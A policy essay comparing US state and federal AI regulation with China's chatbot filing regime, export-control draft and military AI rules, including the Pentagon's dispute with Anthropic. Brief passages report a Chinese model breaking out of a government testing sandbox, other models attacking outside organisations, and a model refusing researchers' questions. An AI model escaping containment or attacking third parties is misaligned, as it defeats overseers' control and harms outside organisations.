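The largest figure that critics of state regulation offer comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the economist expects if businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if the estimate is accurate, it is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI or Google can build the next model.

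Lawyers disagree about how much the frontier laws differ. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and says that together they have in effect set a national standard. The second view is more convincing for the duties described above. A company can satisfy all three states if it reports incidents within 72 hours, files New York's statement and pays for the Illinois audit. Apart from lawyers' fees, following the three laws then costs it little more than following a single law with the strictest version of each rule.

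That solution fails when laws contradict each other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said at a December 2026 debate that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal information they would need to do so. He argued that such conflicts burden small businesses most and might cause them to withdraw from some states. His concern is reasonable, but small businesses do not train frontier models, and the heavier duties in SB 53 do not apply to them.

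Congress may not remove the differences between state laws soon. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Representative Trahan now proposes to let stricter state laws stand. Her revision would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. That comes closer to regulating research than any enacted state law, though a company could still go ahead once it had disclosed the work.

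### Rules on the use of AI

A state can also regulate the schools, hospitals and firms that use AI. Colorado's 2024 act is the standard example. According to Astral Codex Ten, it required any institution that used AI to make decisions about people to assess every year whether the system might discriminate, tell the people affected, and let them appeal.

Alexander, who considers safety rules for developers harmless to American competitiveness, thinks this law could damage it. A company that spends billions on a model can absorb a fixed cost, but a small employer that fears a lawsuit may decide not to use AI. He believes China expects its models to trail for years and hopes to win by putting these slightly weaker models into factories, robots and drones. If he is right, a rule that discourages adoption could hurt the United States more than one that adds 1 per cent to the cost of training.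 He concedes that this harm is hard to measure.

Colorado has since replaced its AI law with a less strict one based on notices. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

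Some conservatives argue that rules speed up adoption. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, published by the Heritage Foundation, writes that Beijing can order people to use AI while Washington has to persuade them. She cites surveys in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought AI products did more good than harm. She also cites survey findings that about three-quarters of respondents said safeguards such as regulation would make them more willing to trust AI.

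Polls about trust in AI are weak evidence of what people would do, and the people who must trust a system often don't decide whether to buy it. A rule that makes a hospital explain its use of AI may make patients feel safer but lead the hospital's lawyers to advise against using it at all. Whether a rule helps or hurts adoption probably depends on how much work it creates for the organisations that must comply.

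### A halt on new computing capacity

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt new AI computing power would clearly slow American developers. It would take away their main advantage over China, which is computing power, while the compute caps that supporters of pacing discuss would only limit that advantage.

Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if no one smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States stopped building, it would give up all of that new capacity. If it had ten times China's capacity when it stopped, and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little over three years.

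The slowdown would be gradual, because existing data centres would keep running. Companies could move chips from serving customers to training, replace old programs with more efficient ones, and go on improving models for some time. They might also rent or build data centres abroad, which a ban limited to American soil would not prevent. That would reduce the slowdown but leave more of the hardware under foreign jurisdiction. These options do not show that a halt would do little harm to the American lead, so its supporters have to argue that rivals would slow down too or that the risks of continuing are worse than losing the lead.

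### Whether civil rules bind the military

Civil AI rules generally exempt armed forces, in democracies as well as in other countries, yet a common form of the race argument compares law-abiding American companies with foreign armies that build whatever they like. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that an organisation sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether that organisation is an army or a private company. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a developer that sells one model to both hospitals and an army must still follow the Act in its civilian business.

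American law has a similar effect. States cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, and California's SB 53 avoids doing so. According to AGORA's text of the act, it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, lets developers redact published documents to protect national security, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Trump's order gives the security services earlier access to new models and does not restrict how they may use them.

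An exemption for military use would not protect the military's supply of frontier models, however, because the Pentagon depends on commercial laboratories for them. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays Al Jazeera's reporting, reports that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in classified systems, reportedly including the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Disclosure rules do not threaten this supply, but a moratorium on training would, because the armed forces could buy no newer model, however broad their own exemption, unless Congress also let companies keep training for defence.

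### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over limits the company itself had set on military use of its AI. In February Anthropic refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation allowed the government to bar military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

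Two courts reached different results on the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The statute in that case concerns the risk of an "adversary" compromising a system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law that covers manipulation by "any person". The majority found a risk in the way Anthropic trains Claude, even if the company cannot reach the model after delivery (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

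According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation. The majority considered that fear reasonable and did not require malice on Anthropic's part, but the dissenting judge thought the statute required it.

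Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

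The dispute supports the race argument on one point, because it shows that a limit built into a model can hamper the armed forces even when no law binds them. A law that made developers train their models to refuse certain tasks could therefore weaken the military even if it never mentioned the military. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no such requirement. The limits in this case came from a private company's contract terms, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company.

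Hegseth's order itself denied the armed forces the newest models of a leading American developer, which no state AI law has done. He may still be right that an unreliable model is worse than none in combat. The government kept using its special version of Claude after the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although the court described this work as limited. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic.

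## What China requires of its AI companies

China has more binding national AI rules than the United States, although people who make the race argument often picture Chinese developers working without rules. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen such rules in China and says they have been the most burdensome in the world over the past four years. Whether this rebuts the race argument depends on what the rules restrict, because a government can tightly control what chatbots say to the public without slowing the development of more capable models.

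### From recommendation algorithms to artificial companions

Beijing has regulated AI one application at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover news feeds, short videos, search results and online shopping. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use a customer's preferences or buying habits to charge unfair prices, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. If a service can sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also file the algorithm with the government and carry out a security assessment.

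Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They cover AI-generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people, and extend the filing duty to companies that only supply the underlying technology.

The measures on generative AI, which matter most for chatbots, took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in April, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft would have required companies to retrain a model within three months of discovering that it had produced unlawful content. The CAC dropped that deadline after public comments and limited the measures to services offered to the public.

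Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a noticeable mark and hidden information in the file. Rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, came into force in July 2026. Sheehan thinks these later rules reflect Beijing's widening concerns, which now extend beyond censorship to psychological harm and the loss of jobs to AI.

Regulators enforce the rules. They took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign this year, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. China still has no general AI law, but the bulletin reports that the country's economic planning agency wants to speed up work on one.

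### How a chatbot reaches the public

Under the 2023 measures, a company must screen its training data for prohibited content before it launches a chatbot. It cannot train on unscreened data and rely on a filter to catch bad answers later.

The company then tests the model with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics. Sheehan gives "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination as examples. To pass, the model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of the questions.

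These checks are part of a security assessment. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the assessment should cover, including the training data, the model and its safeguards.

Finally, the company applies through its local cyberspace office to have the service filed with the CAC. Sheehan describes companies waiting for regulators' approval, so for public chatbots filing is close to licensing. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model needs only to register with the local office. Once the app is running, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

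By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services added in September and October included one offering human-like interaction.

The number of filings has grown quickly. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, with 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It had reached 1,112 by the end of August 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The average rose from about 37 new filings a month in 2025 to about 46 a month in the first eight months of 2026.

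Many companies can now pass the procedure. But the totals leave out companies that failed or gave up, and they do not show how long the successful ones waited. They are also weak evidence about the frontier, since only a handful of Chinese companies build models that compete there.

### What the rules are meant to prevent

According to Sheehan, the main purpose of the 2023 measures was to keep chatbots from producing content that breaks China's censorship rules. The recommendation rules had a similar origin. Several of the rules also protect consumers, for instance from unfair pricing, but none of the five was designed mainly to prevent a catastrophe caused by a very capable model.

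Under the 90 per cent pass mark, a chatbot can mishandle one political question in ten, which a censor may tolerate. The same failure rate would be alarming in a model asked for help with a biological weapon, because a user who is refused can try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, someone who asked ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of getting an answer.

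The checks apply only when a company offers a service to the public, so a laboratory can train a more powerful model and use it internally for research without filing anything under the 2023 measures. Amodei's proposals and Representative Trahan's revised bill target this kind of internal use.

Testing a model's political answers would also not reveal whether it can escape human control. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke out of a testing environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Unlike some American models, it did not then attack other organisations, but researchers said the episode showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls.

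Beijing may be starting to address such risks. In early November an official at the economic planning agency said the government was speeding up new safety standards and wanted developers to build in security measures while they develop their models. The standards are still only planned, but if they become binding and cover hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, they would resemble the rules that American safety campaigners want.

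China's regulations show that democracies are not the only countries that burden their AI companies, but the rules in force do not limit how capable a Chinese model can be. Pointing to them therefore does not address the worry that China will keep building more capable models while the United States holds back. Beijing has its own reasons to avoid such limits. Some prominent Chinese legal scholars make a version of the race argument themselves, saying that the greatest danger AI poses to China is that the country will fall behind.

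### Catching up under heavier rules

Americans could still learn something from China's rules about how much regulation holds back AI companies. Sheehan made this case in June 2026, pointing out that China's best models were already far behind American ones when the generative AI measures took effect in mid-2023, and that the gap looked likely to grow. By early 2025, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were producing models that could compete with American ones and ran more efficiently.

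Sheehan acknowledges that the rules burdened companies. Some waited several months for approval, and others looked at the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial uses of AI. But the industry recovered, which he attributes partly to the way Beijing regulates. It issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write. Officials who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with developers, and enforcement became more reasonable.

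Sheehan says that regulation did not make China catch up and that policy matters far less than money, researchers and computing power. He concludes that strict regulation and rapid progress are compatible, and that the rules under discussion in Washington are much lighter than China's.

That conclusion is sound, but we can't tell from it how much the rules slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe a China without them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese developers went from 18 months behind to six, but would have been only three months behind without the rules. They would have caught up impressively even though regulation slowed them. The comparison also omits the companies that left the field. One of them might have become another DeepSeek, or their departure might have freed engineers and chips for the companies that stayed.

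China also had ways of catching up that could have hidden how much regulation slowed its companies. It produces more top AI researchers than any other country, by Sheehan's account, and large companies such as Alibaba could pay for expensive projects. Its developers could also learn from American models, including by distillation. A country at the frontier has no leader to copy, so it has fewer ways to make up lost time.

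More recent events support Sheehan's view that other factors matter more than China's rules. He writes that American companies regained some of their advantage in the year to June 2026 because they had more capital and computing power. China's rules were strict both when the gap narrowed and when it widened again, so they probably explain little of either change.

Chinese companies' current delays also seem to result mostly from American restrictions. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, missed a November target for its next flagship, and a source told Reuters that new American limits on overseas computing could push the release into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas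 computing power. Both predictions come from unnamed people, who would have good reason not to blame Beijing even if its rules contributed. Still, a chip shortage can plainly hold back a large training run, while testing a model's political answers mainly affects the finished product.

This last point limits what Americans can learn from the comparison. Training a chatbot to avoid forbidden political subjects need not make it much worse at mathematics or programming. But a safety rule that made developers remove a model's ability to find software flaws would take away something customers and the armed forces want. China's experience is better evidence about the burden of paperwork, testing and waiting for approval than about the drawbacks of limiting what models can do.

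The evidence is mixed even on delays. The early ones lasted several months, and Chinese regulators improved only with practice. Sheehan says American officials will struggle to get that practice, though the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has skilled staff who test models with OpenAI and Anthropic. His comparison is therefore strong evidence against the claim that any serious testing rule would give China the lead, but it is less reassuring about a new American licensing office in its first year.

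### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft rules that single out the most capable models. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), it would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17.

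The bans would cover AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). They would also cover high-performance AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) used in those settings, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". The licensing requirements would apply to some tools for finding software flaws, certain chip designs, technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and the core technology of the largest models.

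A model would count as one of these if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The computing threshold is the same as California's, but it would not yet apply to any company. ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the threshold, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount of computing. Four Chinese models did exceed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

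The two thresholds give such different results because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often build models that use only a small part of their network for each task. Such a model can have a huge number of parameters and still need relatively little computation to train. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by building a slightly smaller model, but that model might still fall under the top-ten test. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and ChinaTalk notes that a high place on one narrow measure could be enough.

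Companies would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code and training methods, among other things. Whether a company needed one would depend on how foreigners got access to the model. The Commerce Ministry explained the distinctions in answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How people abroad would use a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
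|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a connection to the company's servers | Not controlled |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Not controlled |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Controlled, with an automatic licence available |
| By running the weights on a foreign customer's own servers | Controlled, licence needed |
| By downloading weights that the company publishes for everyone | Controlled, with an automatic licence available |

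The draft would exempt weights that are already public, so it would not end China's open-weight releases. The ministry says it wants to encourage them, with approval coming almost as soon as a company reports a release. But the government would gain the chance to refuse approval. ChinaTalk sees the exemption as an incentive for companies to publish large models before the rules become final.

One part of the announcement took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. Within a week DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and gone ahead with open-weight releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. ITHome's report relies on a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, which has an interest in making the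 system look painless.

### Why Beijing wants the controls

The Commerce Ministry presents the draft as a safety measure. It says terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that the controls will help ensure AI "remains under human control", as translated in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. It also says the controls are not aimed at any country.

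The concern about hacking has some basis. Ding and Anderson report that in October researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A Chinese government worried about its own networks would not want such tools to spread freely.

But safety cannot explain the whole list, which includes designs for memory chips and software that translates China's minority languages. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who want to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". The registration rules also cover any deal that puts Chinese technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects this rule to Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. Beijing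 later forced the companies to reverse the deal.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft, and the government does not appear to have published a final catalogue since.

Chinese companies had already begun to change their products. Recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are less useful for cyberattacks and better at defence. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Alibaba released its latest flagship without publishing the full weights.

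The draft may have prompted some of this, but it can't be the only cause. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly that models would soon be good enough at hacking and biology to do real harm. Alibaba could also have had commercial reasons for not letting customers download its best model, since they then have to pay the company to use it.

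### Whether the controls slow development or only transfer

On its face, the draft restricts only what leaves China. It does not limit the computing power a company may use at home, or prohibit training a larger model or selling it to Chinese customers. Even the ban on malicious-code technology applies only to exports. A company could train the most powerful model its chips allow and comply fully by keeping the weights in China.

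The controls could still slow development indirectly. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says they are likely to hamper it, because Chinese companies are training ever larger models and would need permission to send them abroad. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A company that cannot easily license such a model abroad will earn less to spend on the next one. Open-weight developers could also lose some of the outside programmers who test and improve their models.

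Computing power may be a more direct problem. Some Chinese developers train models in data centres abroad, and moving restricted code or weights there might count as an export. The draft offers automatic licences to companies that build and run their own centres overseas, but it is less clear how officials would treat companies that rent them. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad could need approval from Beijing while Washington is making those chips harder to rent.

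These effects depend on how officials use their powers. If they grant automatic licences as freely as the ministry has promised, the controls will hinder developers little. If they refuse licences to the best models, developers will sell less abroad, but American companies will also find it harder to study Chinese methods. The security analyst Charles Li told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards the hacking abilities of its models as "strategic assets". If so, it has reason to stop rivals from acquiring them and to keep developing them at home.

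The cuts to hacking ability in recent Chinese models come closer to real restraint, because they affect Chinese users as well as foreign ones. But they are evidence only of what companies have chosen to release. A developer could remove hacking material from the training data for its public model and train another version with the material left in. Neither the filing procedure nor the draft export rules would stop the developer from using that version inside China.

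## Whether China's rules reach its military

China's civil AI rules do not govern what the People's Liberation Army builds or uses. The rules on chatbots apply only to services for the public, and other laws leave military data and networks to the Central Military Commission. The PLA is still subject to rules, but the commission makes them and publishes little about them.

### What Article 2 leaves out

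Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology but have not offered it to the public.

The measures do not mention the armed forces, but they cover only services to the public. A program that summarises intelligence reports for officers is not such a service, so the measures do not apply to it. The exclusion also covers the company or university that wrote the program. A bank's internal chatbot is excluded for the same reason.

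Whether the measures apply depends on who receives the service. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers generative AI services, with no exception for military bodies. Read literally, the measures would apply to an army hospital that launched a chatbot for civilian patients, but not to a private company that sold a targeting program to the air force. Civilian regulators might still hesitate to inspect the hospital. Article 16 assigns supervision to the departments for the internet, economic planning, education, science, industry, policing, broadcasting and publishing, and none of them has authority over the PLA.

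The exclusion was probably meant to help business rather than the army. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, noted that the April 2023 draft did not contain it. They took its addition as a sign that Beijing wanted to encourage innovation and make room for commercial services not aimed at the public. The final text also dropped a requirement that users register under their real names, which fits their reading. The clause is therefore poor evidence that officials intended a loophole for the military, although it creates one.

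Some of the civil rules may still influence a military model indirectly. Article 7 requires providers to train with data and underlying models from lawful sources. If a company offers the same model to the public and the navy, the navy's copy has been trained in the same way as the public one. But the measures do not restrict what the navy does next, including retraining the model on material that a public chatbot could not use.

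### Matters reserved for the Central Military Commission

Other Chinese laws do mention the military. Article 54 of the Data Security Law, as the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces it, leaves the protection of military data to measures that the Central Military Commission will draw up "in accordance with this Law". Article 79 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) says that the commission "shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks". Legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article on AI that promises better ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks, but they left military networks to the commission.

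The two reservations differ slightly. The Data Security Law requires the commission's data rules to be consistent with it, so in principle its general requirements extend to military data, even though civilian officials do not enforce them. The Cybersecurity Law sets no such condition.

This division reflects how the Chinese state is organised. China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense* lists the defence tasks of the State Council, the civilian government, separately from the commission's powers. Those tasks include economic mobilisation and benefits for veterans. A civilian ministry cannot simply send inspectors into a military laboratory. But Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party and chairs the commission, so he could order both the civilian government and the military to observe the same limit.

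Defence contractors may face more rules than chatbot companies in one respect, because Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who runs a network containing state secrets to obey secrecy rules as well as the ordinary ones. The secrecy rules are meant to stop leaks, so a contractor could follow all of them and still build a dangerously unreliable weapon.

China's trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, come closer to covering military work. They apply to research, whether or not anyone offers the result to the public. They require outside experts to check the ethics review of some AI projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where people's safety is at risk. The Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission was one of the ten bodies that issued the measures. This suggests the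 PLA accepts ethics review in principle, but there is no public account of how its laboratories apply it.

Even an ambitious proposal for a general AI law would leave the PLA to regulate itself. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), would require developers of general-purpose AI with broad cognitive abilities to assess its safety regularly and report the results to the government. They would also have to use value alignment, which means training a system to act in line with human values. But Article 95 leaves military AI development and use to the Central Military Commission. The draft also exempts scientific research and free open-source AI, so a civilian laboratory that did early work for the PLA might escape the law too.

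AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) lists the text as proposed but not enacted. The drafters were mostly law professors, and Beijing need not adopt their ideas. But on this point they followed the same formula as the two laws already in force, so a future AI law would probably do the same.

The reservations would matter a great deal if Beijing ever agreed to limit frontier AI, because a limit that only civilian regulators administered would slow Alibaba and DeepSeek but leave a military laboratory free to continue. American negotiators would therefore need a commitment from the Central Military Commission, or from Xi as its chairman.

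### What is public about the PLA's own rules

An army has its own reasons to control AI. Commanders do not want a drone that attacks their own troops or a planning system that reports enemy positions that don't exist. The Chinese Communist Party, which insists on obedience from its generals, is also unlikely to want weapons that nobody can control.

The PLA has general rules on buying and testing equipment. Regulations that took effect in February 2022 provide for tests of technical performance, trials under combat-like conditions and further checks once equipment is in service. State media summaries of the regulations do not explain how testers should judge software that learns from data. Such software can pass every trial and then fail when an enemy changes its camouflage.

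China has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of that treaty requires members to determine whether a new weapon, including an AI weapon, would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This duty concerns the laws of war, so it would not prevent China from building a powerful AI system for planning or cyber-espionage.

The United States discloses more than China. The Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, so critics can argue about what "appropriate" means. The PLA has published no comparable document.

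Outsiders therefore cannot tell what error rate the PLA accepts in a target-recognition system, who may approve its use, or whether a unit may retrain a commercial model without permission. They also do not know whether testers have ever stopped a project because the AI was unsafe. The PLA keeps far more ordinary matters secret, so the absence of public documents is not evidence that it has no rules. But there is as little evidence that the PLA is careful as there is that it is reckless. Even a complete set of rules would not show whether officers follow them.

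### What China has promised abroad

China's diplomats have been more open than its generals. In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in Geneva. In it, China called on states to be cautious and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. It also said weapons should remain under human control and people should be able to suspend them at any time.

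In 2022 China proposed a ban at the same forum on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things people did not expect. A weapon seems to need all five to be unacceptable, so a lethal drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would be allowed. China could therefore support the ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons that worry other countries.

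China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in 2023, but did not endorse the more detailed document that followed in Seoul in 2024. It also has not joined the US declaration on military AI, launched in 2023. Beijing may distrust initiatives led by Washington and its allies, so the fact that it hasn't backed them is only weak evidence of what the PLA intends.

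China's clearest commitment on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement was not a treaty and included no means of verification. It also leaves out much of what AI could do in a nuclear force. For example, a system that warned of an incoming attack or recommended targets could strongly influence a president who still made the final decision.

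The nuclear statement is fairly believable because it requires little sacrifice from either side. Neither leader has an obvious reason to give a machine the authority to start a nuclear war, and Xi would be giving up his own power if he did. A promise to hold back a useful AI weapon would test Beijing's sincerity much more, and China has made no such promise.

### What procurement records show

Researchers learn most about the PLA's use of AI from its procurement records. Military units publish some of their tenders and contract awards, and analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have collected thousands of them.

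In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 AI-related contracts that PLA units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. The buyers wanted AI for tasks such as analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, and guiding drones. The analysts estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Only 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers they identified were under American export controls or sanctions.

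McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) uses a larger and more recent sample of 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The winners included 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were neither state-owned defence companies nor state research institutes.

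By these figures, more than 1,200 organisations won only one contract each. The PLA was evidently willing to try many suppliers. A single contract may mean that the project succeeded or that nobody wanted to repeat it.

Both studies rely on records that the PLA chose to publish. Its most sensitive projects are probably missing, so these are better evidence of routine purchases than of the most advanced work. The records also cannot show how well a system performed after delivery.

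### The House report on DeepSeek and Qwen

Two committees of the US House of Representatives added newer records in November 2026. Their investigation was mainly about how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies that gave them documents. None of the five main findings in the committees' report is about the PLA, though the report has one annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force and another that is classified.

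The military evidence comes largely from procurement notices described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The notices concern the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM.

| Date of notice | What the military wanted | What the notice leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM models on a military office network, with scope to adapt them locally | Whether staff used them for anything beyond office work |
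| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen | Whether the models would advise commanders or only handle documents |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment for computer attack and defence | Whether the trainees would be attackers, defenders or both |

The July notice is the most worrying because it called for a model that could support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Those are offensive skills, but defenders also train against simulated attacks, so the wording doesn't show whether the range was for attack or defence. The committees identified no real operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

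After issuing a tender, the buyer still has to choose a supplier, install the software, test it and persuade officers to use it, and the project can fail at any point. The notices show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not that an AI model is helping to command Chinese forces or that one has broken into a foreign network.

They also don't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba helped the military. DeepSeek's weights are public, so a contractor could install the model on a military server without telling the company.

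The committees reported that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits might have concerned a joint project, a sales pitch or the security of Zhipu's own network.

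Zhipu would be a valuable partner for a cyber unit. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that America's standards agency considered Zhipu's newest model the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model yet released. But since Zhipu published the weights, the unit could have used that model without visiting the company. A close relationship would matter more if it gave the PLA unreleased models or help from the engineers who built them.

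The two committee chairmen are Republicans who want tougher policies towards Chinese AI, and their report recommends several. That is a reason to be careful with their interpretation, especially of the visits, but less of a reason to doubt the notices, which the Chinese military wrote for its own purposes.

### Civil-military fusion

Under its policy of civil-military fusion, China uses civilian companies, universities and research for defence, and moves military technology into the civilian economy. Xi made the policy a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he took charge of a new party commission to oversee it. That year's national AI plan applied the policy to AI. Officials have used the phrase less in public since foreign governments began citing the policy as a reason for sanctions, but the contracts of 2023 and 2024 suggest that the practice has continued.

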